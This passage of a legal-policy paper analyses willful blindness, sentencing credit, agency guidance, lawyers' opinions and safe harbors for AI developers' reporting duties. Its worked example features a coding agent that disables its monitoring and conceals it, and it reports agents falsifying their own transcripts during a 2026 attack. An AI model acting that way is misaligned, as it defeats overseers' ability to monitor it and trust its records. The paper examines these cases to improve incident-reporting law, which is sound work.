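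A company can also deliberately avoid knowledge. The Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) concerned Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that wanted to supply deep fryers to an American company. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The fryer came from a foreign market, so it carried no US patent markings. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion.

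The law on encouraging others to infringe a patent required knowledge of the infringement, and there was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known of the patent before SEB sued its customer. Eight of the nine justices held that willful blindness was equivalent to knowledge. It has two elements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

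This test is stricter than recklessness and much stricter than negligence. The Court rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" because it required neither a belief that the fact was highly probable nor an active effort to avoid learning it. Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test, and Justice Alito could see no motive for keeping the lawyer uninformed except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

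Justice Kennedy dissented. He did not think a person knows something if they believe it is highly probable but still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. A defense lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying, for example, may be less to blame than one who arranges the lie.

Kennedy's first point is persuasive when the law is unclear. A developer may hear that its reading is probably wrong, study the question, and sincerely decide that it is right. There may also be no answer to avoid learning, because nobody can look up what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means before a court or agency has interpreted it, whereas Pentalpha could have found SEB's patent by looking. The doctrine applies more readily when a developer avoids learning facts, such as what its model did to its monitoring, or avoids asking a regulator that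 would have answered. It can also cover law that a company could have learned. In the bank's case, the judge let the jury infer knowledge from a conscious effort not to learn about the reporting rules.

### A doubt that never reaches the executives

Suppose again that a developer's coding agent switches off its monitoring and hides the fact. The safety team thinks this probably shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and writes this in an internal discussion. The company's lawyers approve a narrower reading of the rule, under which no report is due. The executives receive a one-line note saying that the legal department has cleared the matter, and they never hear of the safety team's view. A court later rules that the company had to report.

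In one version, the lawyers read the safety team's discussion and sincerely disagreed with it. In the other, a manager sent the lawyers a summary that left out the concealment. In this example, the statute requires knowledge or recklessness under the actual-belief test, which depends on what the company really thought.

| Doctrine | Lawyers knew everything and disagreed | Lawyers never heard of the concealment |
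|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | Depends on whether the team's doubt counts, or the lawyers privately shared it | Liable if the manager knew a report was probably due |
| Collective knowledge | Weak case, because the views conflict | Strong case, because the pieces fit together |
| Willful blindness of the executives | Not shown | Not shown, unless they arranged not to hear |
| Senior-officer attribution | Not liable | Not liable |

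The hardest issue under respondeat superior is whether the safety team's doubt counts. The D.C. Circuit wrote that SAIC would have been at fault if individual employees had known of both the conflicts and the duty to disclose them, and it did not require those employees to be the ones who sent the bills. That helps the government, but the employees in that example would have known both facts, whereas here the safety team holds an opinion about the law that the people responsible for legal questions considered and rejected. Some courts in securities cases also look for the guilty mind in the person who made or approved the false statement. Courts should not find a company reckless merely because someone in it disagreed, since no large company could then act on a contested reading.

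The lawyers' confidence is therefore central in the first version. If they read the team's arguments and thought the company would probably lose, they were aware of a serious risk, and so was the company. If they were sincerely confident, the company has a good defense.

Collective knowledge works very differently in the two versions because opinions often can't be added together the way facts can. When the lawyers don't know about the concealment, the team knows the missing fact and the lawyers know that such a fact would require a report, so together they know that a report is due. When the lawyers know everything, their confidence and the team's doubt amount only to a disagreement. Even in the second version, a criminal conviction would need proof of intent, such as a history of summaries that leave out the awkward parts.

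Merely not hearing about a problem does not make the executives willfully blind. Their legal position would be worse if they had told the legal department to send conclusions without reasons because they expected the reasons to be bad. The doctrine has a weakness here, because a company's habits can filter out bad news without anyone deciding to filter it.

European law gives the executives' ignorance much less weight. In the Deutsche Wohnen case, the EU's top court held that regulators can fine a company for a data protection violation without showing that its management committed the violation or even knew about it. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, the one-line note to the executives would not protect the company from a fine.

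Almost none of this matters for SB 53's reporting penalty, because the act states no fault requirement. The date the company "discovered" the incident does matter, but the act does not specify whose discovery counts. If the safety team's does, the fifteen days to report may run out while the lawyers are still debating.

### Credit for compliance

Federal sentencing law gives companies explicit credit for trying to obey the law. Chapter 8 of the US Sentencing Guidelines sets out how judges should fine organizations for federal crimes such as fraud, though judges may depart from it. It does not apply to civil penalties under SB 53 or the New York and Illinois acts, and none of the three acts has a similar provision.

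The calculation starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 5 |
| Senior people took part in the crime, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it | +1 to +5, rising with the size of the company |
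| Similar misconduct in the recent past | +1 or +2 |
| Breach of a court order or of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| Effective compliance program | −3 |
| Prompt self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −5 |
| Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility, without self-reporting | −2 |
| Acceptance of responsibility only | −1 |

The score sets a minimum and a maximum multiplier for the base fine. For scores from 1 to 10, the minimum is 0.2 times the score and the maximum is 0.4 times the score, so a score of 5 gives a range of 1 to 2. Scores above 10 count as 10, which gives a range of 2 to 4. For scores of 0 or below, the range is 0.05 to 0.2.

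Suppose a developer with 1,500 employees gains $20 million by lying to a federal agency about its safety testing, which sets the base fine at $20 million. If a senior executive was willfully ignorant of the lie, the company's size adds 4 points to its culpability score, raising it to 9 and making the fine range $36 million to $72 million. A separate statute usually caps the fine for one offense at twice the gain or loss, so the judge would choose between $36 million and $40 million.

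Now suppose only junior staff were involved. With no compliance program and no cooperation, the score is 5 and the range is $20 million to $40 million. An effective program cuts the score to 2 and the range to $8 million to $16 million. If the company also cooperates and accepts responsibility after it is caught, the score falls to 0 and the range to $1 million to $4 million.

The guidelines treat an executive as willfully ignorant if they knew of circumstances that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and failed to do so. This test is much looser than the one in Global-Tech. An executive who saw worrying signs and asked nothing might not have "known" of the crime for purposes of a conviction, yet could still raise the company's score by up to 5 points.

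To earn the 3 points, a program must include training, monitoring and auditing, and a way for employees to report problems without fear of retaliation. One crime does not prove that the program was ineffective. But a company usually loses the points if senior people were involved in the crime, or if the company unreasonably delayed reporting it after finding out.

Compliance can also affect whether prosecutors bring charges. The Justice Department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, tells them to ask whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The developer in the worked case would have trouble showing that its program worked in practice, because its safety team spotted the problem but the people who could have overruled the lawyers never found out.

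There is an economic reason for giving this credit. If a company is liable for all its employees' crimes, however hard it tried to prevent them, then looking for crimes mostly produces evidence against the company. Mukherjee and Chang cite the law professor Jennifer Arlen, who argues that liability should depend on how much a firm invests in monitoring and policing itself.

### Reasons not to look

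The same difficulty affects safety testing. In an invented example, a new model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous flaw. Releasing the model with the flaw would cause $100 million of harm, and fixing the flaw would cost $50 million. A reliable test is almost free.

If the developer must pay for all the harm regardless of fault, releasing without a test costs it $30 million on average. Testing, and fixing the flaw if there is one, costs $15 million, so it tests. If it must pay only for flaws it actually knew about, releasing without a test costs it nothing, so it doesn't test, even though the flaw and the harm are the same.

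A developer that sees a 30% chance of a flaw is not willfully blind, because it does not believe a flaw is highly probable. It might be reckless, because a 30% chance of causing $100 million of harm, when a cheap test would remove it, is a good candidate for a substantial and unjustifiable risk. But recklessness requires the developer to be aware of the 30% chance, and a developer could try to avoid making even a rough estimate.

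In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) discuss chatbots that defame people or encourage self-harm. They argue that where liability requires recklessness or more, developers might protect themselves by not asking what their models say or why. Training a model to stop producing some kind of false statement also creates a risk for the company, because the training could become evidence that it knew the model produced such statements.

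Courts make the problem worse when they require specific knowledge. In copyright cases, a website's general awareness that some users post infringing videos has not been enough. By analogy, a company that knows its chatbot sometimes falsely accuses people of crimes might escape liability, while one that searched for examples and found a false accusation against a named person would have to act on it. Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI and consider instead whether the developer followed standard practices for reducing the risk. They reject strict liability because it might shut down the industry.

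Negligence law reduces the incentive to stay ignorant but doesn't remove it. A developer that discovers an unfamiliar danger has to respond to it, and its test report becomes a victim's best evidence that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that never looked can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. That argument would fail for a well-known danger, but it is more plausible for new kinds of model behavior, where the public depends heavily on developers to find the danger.

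SB 53 adds to the problem that fault standards create, because several of its duties begin only once the developer has learned something. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. A safety framework may promise extra safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, and the company usually relies on its own tests to tell whether one has.

Internal use is the clearest example. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Institute for Law & AI points out that they need to submit only the assessments they choose to conduct, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements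 during drafting and made the summaries confidential, so the public can't check them either.

Developers do have other reasons to test. Customers dislike unreliable models, and engineers need to know what went wrong in order to fix it. These reasons are strong for faults that users will notice but weaker for rare dangers that mostly threaten people who aren't customers.

Avoiding written records doesn't reliably protect a company either. Eli Lilly had no early document justifying its interpretation, and this counted against it at trial. A company that avoids recording its doubts gives up a record of having considered the matter honestly.

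### Making ignorance cost more

One remedy is to require testing, so that a developer who doesn't test breaks the law. The AI Act does this for the most capable models, and the required evaluations include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The Code of Practice calls for results from a "fully elicited" model, meaning that testers have made a real effort to bring out everything it can do. This makes it harder to comply with a token test, though regulators would need considerable expertise to spot one.

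The penalty for skipping a test also has to be large enough to deter the developer. In the invented example, testing costs the developer $15 million on average because the developer may then have to fix the flaw. A maximum penalty of $1 million, as in SB 53, would not change its decision even if it were certain to be caught.

A detection duty does the same for incidents once a model is in use. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, in order to discourage willful blindness. It also wants the state to make them preserve evidence of an incident for five years. AI agents can make that evidence unreliable. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. A developer that kept only the transcripts would have ended up with a misleading record without intending to.

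The institute also proposes that developers report any other incident they believe bears materially on public safety. It argues that this wouldn't create legal uncertainty, because each developer knows what it believes. That is true, but the duty would depend entirely on belief, so it would again favor a company that avoided forming an opinion. This reporting duty would work only alongside the detection duty and a fixed list of reportable events.

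Employees can prevent a company from deliberately staying ignorant. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for safety staff to report concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the act, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Together with the legal protection for staff who report, this could change the worked case considerably. If a member of the safety team had used the channel, the executives could no longer claim never to have heard of the doubt. But the channel works only if employees notice a problem and are worried enough to report it.

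A developer that should have known can still be liable for negligence. In the invented example, testing costs $15 million, and the expected cost of not testing is $30 million multiplied by the chance that a court would find it careless to release the model without a test. The developer therefore tests only if that chance is above 50%. Early in a technology's life the chance may be lower, because a victim would have to show which tests a reasonable developer would have run when few developers had run them. Published testing requirements would help victims too, by giving courts a standard for judging the developer's conduct.

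## Official guidance and lawyers' opinions

Courts may take years to rule on a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk", and developers have to act on it in the meantime. They mostly rely on the interpretations officials publish and on lawyers' advice about which interpretations they think courts would accept.

### What counts as authoritative guidance

Guidance can defeat the reasonable-reading defense, but judges have been strict about which guidance qualifies. Safeco kept its defense despite a staff letter that went against its reading, because the letter was not binding. In *Schutte*, the 2021 ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in *SuperValu*, the Seventh Circuit recognized only appeals court precedent and guidance from the relevant agency as authoritative, according to Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Endorses Objective Reasonableness as a Defense under the FCA*.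 Arnold & Porter's *Seventh Circuit Reaffirms Objective Scienter Under FCA* (2022) points out that the court did not say whether the agency's guidance had to be binding.

In *Proctor v. Safeway, Inc.* (2022), the Seventh Circuit rejected a footnote in a Medicare and Medicaid agency manual as authoritative guidance. The agency could revise the manual at any time, and the judges did not think one footnote in a long document could support triple damages. They also disregarded warnings that came from anyone other than the agency.

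An interpretation that the government has not disclosed carries even less weight. In a 2015 case, the pump maker MWI had certified to the Export-Import Bank, which financed its sales to Nigeria, that it paid its agent only "regular commissions". According to the National Law Review, MWI argued that the government had not told the company how it interpreted the phrase until after the government joined a whistleblower's lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit found the phrase ambiguous and MWI's reading reasonable, and it overturned $580,000 in penalties.

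The Supreme Court's SuperValu decision vacated both Seventh Circuit rulings and made the formality of guidance much less important. Under the actual-belief test, an informal warning counts against a company if someone there read it and believed it.

Suppose California's Office of Emergency Services posted a web page saying that developers must report any model that disables its monitoring and hides the fact. A court following *Proctor* might give the page no weight, because the office doesn't bring penalty suits and has no general power to make rules under SB 53. Under the actual-belief test, however, an email from the safety team forwarding the page to the lawyers could be the government's best evidence of what the developer believed. This difference wouldn't affect SB 53's own reporting penalty, which requires no fault, but it would matter in a suit under another statute, such as the False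 Claims Act.

### Fair notice

A company facing a no-fault penalty can use neither test, but it can still argue under the Constitution that the government gave it no fair warning. The D.C. Circuit applied this argument to regulators in *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). General Electric drained PCBs, which are toxic chemicals, from old transformers, flushed the transformers with solvent, and distilled the used solvent to recycle some of it. The Environmental Protection Agency interpreted its disposal rules as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000.

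The court accepted the agency's reading as permissible but threw out General Electric's fine. It asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standards with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's public statements. General Electric could not have, because the rules were unclear and the agency itself had struggled to settle on a reading. The agency could enforce its reading in future but could not punish the company for failing to anticipate it.

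Drug companies had for decades treated the representatives who visit doctors as "outside salesmen", who get no overtime pay. The Department of Labor never objected until it began filing briefs supporting the representatives' lawsuits. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to defer to those briefs, because companies should not have "to divine the agency's interpretations in advance". It then interpreted the law itself and ruled for SmithKline.

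Under the fair notice defense, as under the reasonable-reading defense, a company's private doubts don't count against it. Fair notice applies whatever the fault standard, so it may be a developer's main protection against SB 53's penalties, but it is probably harder to win than the reasonable-reading defense. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, partly because a business can study the law in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. The "ascertainable certainty" test comes from federal cases about agencies' own rules, and a California judge reading a state statute need not adopt it. The defense usually fails if the company received a direct warning, because it then had notice.

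### After Loper Bright

For forty years, federal courts often had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In *Encino Motorcars* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a court deferred if the statute was ambiguous, the agency had authority to make rules about it, and its reading was reasonable. The Labor Department lost that deference in that case because it had dropped a long-held position with almost no explanation.

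*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended this deference. Judges now decide for themselves what a federal statute means. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept it since. If Congress expressly tells an agency to define a term, the court mainly checks that the agency stayed within its instructions. Loper Bright did not overturn the separate, narrower deference that agencies get when they interpret their own regulations. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Says DOL May Change Regulatory Interpretations without Undertaking Rulemaking* notes that the court makes the final decision even in those cases.

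A company that disagrees with a federal agency therefore has a better chance of winning than it did before 2024. It can also claim more credibly that it sincerely expected a court to reject the agency's view. But a company that relies on an agency's lenient reading is less protected than it used to be, because a victim can now ask a judge to disregard that reading.

Loper Bright interprets a federal statute on administrative procedure, so it doesn't control how state courts read SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would affect the federal AI regulator that three proposals in Congress would create. If Congress wants that regulator to settle what "catastrophic risk" means, the safest course is to say so in the statute that creates it.

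### Brussels guidelines and New York rules

The European Commission published guidelines on general-purpose AI models in July 2025. They explain how the Commission, the only body that enforces the rules for these models, intends to apply those rules. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's top court has the final say on the AI Act. They also set numerical thresholds for vague terms. For example, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original did.

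Guidelines like these constrain the Commission itself. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about guidelines on competition fines, the EU's top court held that the Commission had limited its own discretion by publishing them, and could not depart from them without risking a breach of general principles such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations. A provider that follows a lenient passage in the AI guidelines is therefore fairly safe from a fine, at least until the Commission revises it. A provider that reads the rules more narrowly than the guidelines do can expect the Commission to act on the guidelines' reading, and would then have to persuade the judges that the narrower one is right. The guidelines give little protection against private suits in national courts.

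New York can go further, because the amended RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services make rules "as needed", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has almost a decade of experience regulating cybersecurity. A valid rule binds developers, and a court will normally enforce it if it is rational and stays within the statute. The department could, for instance, list the kinds of deception that demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that preferred a narrower reading would then have to persuade a court to strike down the rule. A New York rule would not bind a California court, but SB 53 uses the same phrase, so California's Attorney General could cite the rule.

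Rulemaking power does not guarantee clear rules. In 2004, Congress imposed harsh tax treatment on companies that move offshore without "substantial business activities" in their new home. The tax authorities needed ten years and three attempts to define that phrase, as Raskolnikov recounts. They began with a test that weighed several factors, with a safe harbor and examples. They then dropped the safe harbor and examples but kept the factors. The final version requires 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, argues that beyond some point extra complexity makes the law less certain.

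### Graded opinions in tax

When officials give no guidance, companies turn to their lawyers. Tax lawyers have the most developed way of expressing doubt. They grade their opinions, and practitioners attach rough odds to each grade. The odds for the top four grades below come from Raskolnikov. *Six Degrees of Graduation*, also by Raskolnikov, gives the odds for the last grade and also puts substantial authority at about 40% or more.

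| Grade of opinion | Rough chance that the position would be upheld |
|---|---|
| "Will" | 85–95% |
| "Should" | 65–85% |
| More likely than not | Just over 50% |
| Substantial authority | 30–50% |
| Reasonable basis | About 25% |

The grade of an opinion can determine whether a deal closes. In 2016, a $33 billion merger between the energy companies Williams and Energy Transfer collapsed after the law firm Latham & Watkins declined to give a "should" opinion on the deal's tax treatment. A judge found the refusal reasonable and let Energy Transfer withdraw.

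A company that substantially understates its income tax owes a penalty of 20% of the resulting underpayment. In ordinary cases, it escapes this penalty if it had substantial authority for its position, or if it had only a reasonable basis but disclosed the position to the IRS. According to eCFR's *Substantial understatement of income tax*, the test for substantial authority is objective, so the taxpayer's own belief is irrelevant, as are the odds of an audit. A lawyer's opinion is not itself an authority, though the statutes, regulations and cases it relies on can be.

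A tax position that is "merely arguable" does not meet even the lowest passing standard, reasonable basis, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The Treasury declined to rank that standard formally against the others (Federal Register, 1998), so most of the percentages lawyers attach to the standards are their own shorthand. Lawsky's *Probably?* argues that such a percentage describes how strongly a lawyer believes something, not how often courts would uphold the position if they heard the case repeatedly.

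Tax law's basic penalty rule works like the reasonable-reading defense but sets a higher bar. A taxpayer whose position has substantial authority pays no penalty, even if it privately thinks the position will probably lose. For certain transactions that taxpayers must report because they are prone to abuse, Congress added a requirement of belief. To avoid a penalty, the taxpayer must have disclosed the facts, had substantial authority, and reasonably believed that its treatment was more likely than not correct, according to OpenJurist.

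Requiring a reading of the law to have a higher chance of being right before it is protected can make a large difference when the law is very vague. In the invented example where the legal limit could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, a defense that protected every possible reading led the developer to a risk level of 10, where the net social value was 0. If the defense covered only readings with at least a 40% chance of being right, the developer would stop at 6, and the net value would be 24 out of a possible 25. But this result depends on the developer's lawyers grading readings honestly. If they gave a reading with a 20% chance the grade meant for 40%, and a court accepted that grade, the developer would go to 8 and the net value would fall to 16.

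### How advice becomes more lenient

Raskolnikov describes how grades can slip in this way without anyone lying. Suppose a tax break requires a company to transfer "substantially all" of its assets. Lawyers first give "should" opinions to clients that transfer 80%. Some of these deals go ahead without a government challenge, and the lawyers take this as confirmation. They start giving the stronger "will" opinion at 80%, and can then give "should" opinions to clients that transfer less. Clients push for this because each percentage point they transfer costs them money. The accepted percentage only moves down, although the law has not changed. In one illustration, which Raskolnikov calls extreme, a client's chance of success falls from 91% to 19%.

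Raskolnikov also identifies a slower effect that needs no pressure from clients. Lawyers talk to each other and settle on the same answer, which makes the law seem clearer than it is, so clients leave a smaller margin for error. In his model, a client who overestimates how clear the law is can think a position is 98% safe when it is really 63% safe.

He calls this account somewhat speculative. It rests on his time in practice and conversations with other lawyers, and outsiders can't check it because the advice is confidential. But it is plausible, and reporting duties for AI developers may be especially prone to the process he describes. The tax authorities will almost certainly look at a large public merger, so their failure to challenge one is some evidence that they accept its tax treatment. By contrast, if a developer's lawyers decide that a deceptive coding agent need not be reported,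 the state never learns of the incident and can't object. The next developer's lawyers may still hear that someone took this position and had no trouble.

A regulator can stop the drift by clarifying the law or by announcing that it is still unclear. US tax officials have occasionally reminded practitioners that the government does not recognize the "Wall Street Rule", the idea that officials can't challenge a widely accepted treatment of a transaction. In 1999, Securities and Exchange Commission staff warned accountants not to assume that a misstatement below 5% is immaterial.

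Regulators' reminders that the law remains unclear take little effort, and they make it harder for an industry to argue, as the drug companies did in *Christopher*, that official silence amounted to approval. They do less to provide fair notice, because they don't tell anyone what the law requires. An AI regulator that wants to penalize developers for reading a rule narrowly should publish its own reading before it sees any cases.

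Tax officials have other ways to slow the drift. According to *When the IRS Prefers Not to*, they can require companies to report particular kinds of transactions, which discourages most taxpayers from using them and spares the government from losing a test case. But courts then hear fewer cases, and the law develops more slowly. The government can also regulate lawyers' opinions. Cantley reports that the Treasury proposed this in 2002 for transactions that taxpayers must report. Lawsky supports strict standards for what opinions must contain, because they can correct a lawyer's overconfidence. She also suggests that clearer tax law could reduce compliance if taxpayers dislike uncertainty, which conflicts with the results of Raskolnikov's simulations.

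### Relying on counsel

A company accused of knowingly breaking the law may answer that it did what its lawyer advised. To use this advice-of-counsel defense, it generally has to show that it asked before it acted, told the lawyer every important fact, and followed the advice in good faith. Pentalpha would have failed this test because it hid its copying from its patent lawyer. Most courts treat the defense as evidence that the company lacked a guilty state of mind, so it helps only where liability depends on fault. It could decide a case under the False Claims Act. Under SB 53 it would help mainly with the exception for public statements made in good faith, and in the EU it would hardly help.

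Conversations with lawyers are normally privileged, meaning that opponents can't see them. A company that relies on legal advice as a defense in court gives up the privilege for that advice and for other communications on the same subject. It can't produce the memo that approved its reading of a rule and withhold an email in which another lawyer called that reading unlikely to hold up in court. If it went to a second law firm because the first rejected its reading, it has to disclose the first firm's answer too.

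A company can lose attorney-client privilege by claiming that it believed its conduct was lawful, even if it never mentions its lawyers. In *United States v. Bilzerian* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a defendant who testified that he believed his conduct was lawful would open his discussions with his lawyers to questioning. The US Tax Court applied similar reasoning in *AD Investment 2000 Fund v. Commissioner* (2014), ordering two partnerships to hand over their lawyers' opinions after they claimed to have reasonably believed that their tax treatment was probably correct.

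SuperValu makes these rulings more important because a company's belief is now its main defense under the False Claims Act. A developer that wants to prove it sincerely read a duty narrowly may have to either disclose its legal files or persuade a jury without them. The reasonable-reading defense avoids this choice because it depends on the text and the public guidance. Some lawyers may respond to the risk of disclosure by sharing their doubts only by phone.

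### Asking the regulator first

A company can sometimes get an answer from the government before it acts. The FTC, the federal agency for competition and consumer protection, considers requests for advisory opinions on substantial or novel questions that no clear precedent settles, or on matters of significant public interest. The Commission's rules protect a company that fully disclosed the facts and relied on such an opinion in good faith. Advice from its staff is weaker. FTC (2010) staff told an accountants' association that they had "no present intention" of recommending a challenge to its new rule, so they could still recommend one later. Tax rulings are firmer. A ruling issued to a taxpayer counts as substantial authority for that taxpayer, unless the taxpayer misstated the facts or the government has since changed or revoked the ruling (eCFR).

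Whether a developer gains by asking the regulator depends heavily on the fault standard. If the regulator's answer in the invented example shows exactly where a court would put the limit, the developer stays within it unless the limit is so strict that exceeding it and paying for the harm is cheaper. The table gives the developer's expected payoff.

| Rule | Limit between 4 and 6: silent | Limit between 4 and 6: asks | Limit between 0 and 10: silent | Limit between 0 and 10: asks |
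|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault needed | 32.4 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 36.8 |
| Reasonable-reading defense | 42.0 | 37.3 | 50.0 | 36.8 |
| Actual belief, 50% trigger | 37.5 | 37.3 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| Actual belief, 25% trigger | 34.9 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 36.8 |

When liability doesn't require fault, the developer gains about 5 by asking for guidance. When the law protects any reasonable reading, the developer loses about 13 by asking about the vaguer rule, because the answer removes the doubt that protects it. Under that defense, though, asking is better for society, with a net social value of about 20 on average, compared with 0 if the developer stays silent.

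The table leaves out several drawbacks of asking officials for guidance. Officials may give a stricter answer than a court would, because the public will blame them for approving something that ends in disaster but rarely for saying no. The request reveals facts about an unreleased model. If the regulator publishes its answer, competitors learn from it without having to ask, although they also have to meet the same standard. Answers take time, too. A developer can ask months ahead whether a planned safeguard satisfies its framework, but it can't wait for an opinion when an incident report is due in 72 hours.

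Developers can't always get official advice on what a rule means. SB 53 sets up no procedure for advance opinions, and California's Attorney General gives formal legal opinions to public officials, not to companies. New York's general administrative procedure law lets people petition an agency for a declaratory ruling, which binds the agency. But New York's Attorney General brings the RAISE Act's penalty suits and might not feel bound by a ruling from the Department of Financial Services. In the EU, a provider can approach the AI Office, and under Schenker a precise written assurance from the Commission is one of the few things that could excuse a mistake.

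If the law requires fault and a regulator offers answers, a company with serious doubts takes a greater risk by not asking. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower could call that deliberate ignorance. A developer that thought its reading would probably be rejected, and could have had an answer within a week, would have trouble explaining to a jury why it never asked.

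## Safe harbors

A developer that can't get an official answer about an unclear duty may still be able to rely on a safe harbor, a provision that removes or reduces liability for companies that meet stated conditions. The duty remains unclear, but the conditions should be easier to apply.

Safe harbors differ in what a company must do to qualify and in how much protection they give. Immunity ends the case in the company's favor. A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the company was careful until the other side produces evidence that it wasn't. Leniency only lowers the penalty.

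| What the company must do | Example | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a clearly defined act | Publishing SB 53's transparency report inside a longer document | The state treats it as complying |
| Follow a named standard | The EU's Code of Practice | A recognized way to show compliance, and possibly a lower fine |
| Get a certificate from a private body | The first version of SB 813, a California bill | A defense against victims' suits |
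| Act in good faith | Making a reasonable public statement about risk under SB 53 | No violation |
| Report a mistake | Pilots' safety reports to NASA | No fine or suspension |

### Clear acts and named standards

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers already publish "system cards" describing a model's tests and limits, and the law lets them comply by putting the required information there. This provision needs almost no interpretation, but it settles only where the information goes.

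SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated text counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it does so.

Opting in carries a risk, because a developer that then violates the federal text also violates California law. For example, if the designated text sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, a developer that has opted in violates SB 53 by reporting an ordinary incident on the fifth day. Without opting in, it would have had fifteen days. If the designated text is only guidance, opting in makes it binding. The clause is therefore most useful to a developer that must follow the federal text anyway or finds it much clearer than California's.

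The EU's Code of Practice is much broader. Independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers may rely on it to show compliance only until the EU adopts a harmonized technical standard. A provider that follows a harmonized standard would be presumed to comply. A provider that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

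The Commission can still find that a provider that signed the Code broke the Act, and the EU's top court can interpret the Act differently from the Code. But the Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, so they have a narrower set of questions to answer. A provider that followed the Code would also have a strong argument that it was not negligent, because the Commission had endorsed the Code.

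Each signatory to the Code sets its own criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable, subject to review by the AI Office. A provider that sets loose criteria can keep its commitments more easily, as can a large developer that does so under SB 53.

Some American states have relied on the risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Ohio has taken a similar approach to cybersecurity since 2018. A business whose written security program reasonably conforms to a recognized standard, such as one of NIST's, has a defense if victims of a data breach sue it for careless security.

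Colorado's 2024 AI act included a safe harbor for companies using AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The act would have required these companies to take reasonable care, which they could show by maintaining a risk program consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the old act took effect. The new act applies from January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments that companies needed for the old safe harbor, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies that built a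 risk program to qualify for the safe harbor have lost that protection, but they no longer owe the duty either.

Texas still credits the NIST framework, but much more narrowly than summaries of its law tend to suggest. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback from other people, testing, or following state agencies' guidelines, whether or not it uses NIST's framework. A defendant that finds the violation through an internal review is protected only if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

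The Texas act also presumes that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". This presumption gives companies little protection, because reasonable care does not excuse intentional discrimination. The act's main bans on private companies concern intent, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

An advantage of the Texas rule on testing is that developers can use their tests as a defense, whereas under many fault standards those tests create evidence against them. But the rule doesn't require developers to fix what they find, so read literally, it would protect a company that discovered a violation in testing and did nothing. A judge might reject that reading. A separate clause gives companies 60 days after a warning to fix a violation, document the fix and change their policies.

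### Good faith and reasonable mistakes

SB 53's exception for reasonable public statements made in good faith encourages developers to publish more. Without it, a developer could be penalized for any sentence in a safety report that a court later found misleading, so a cautious lawyer would delete most of the report.

An early version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, went further and excused some mistakes about whether a model was dangerous at all. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil 2024) describes two ways to comply. A developer could adopt a list of safeguards, or it could certify that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". To certify, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had certain hazardous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or cause $500 million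 of damage through cyberattacks. A developer that relied in good faith on a reasonable but wrong conclusion would not have violated the act.

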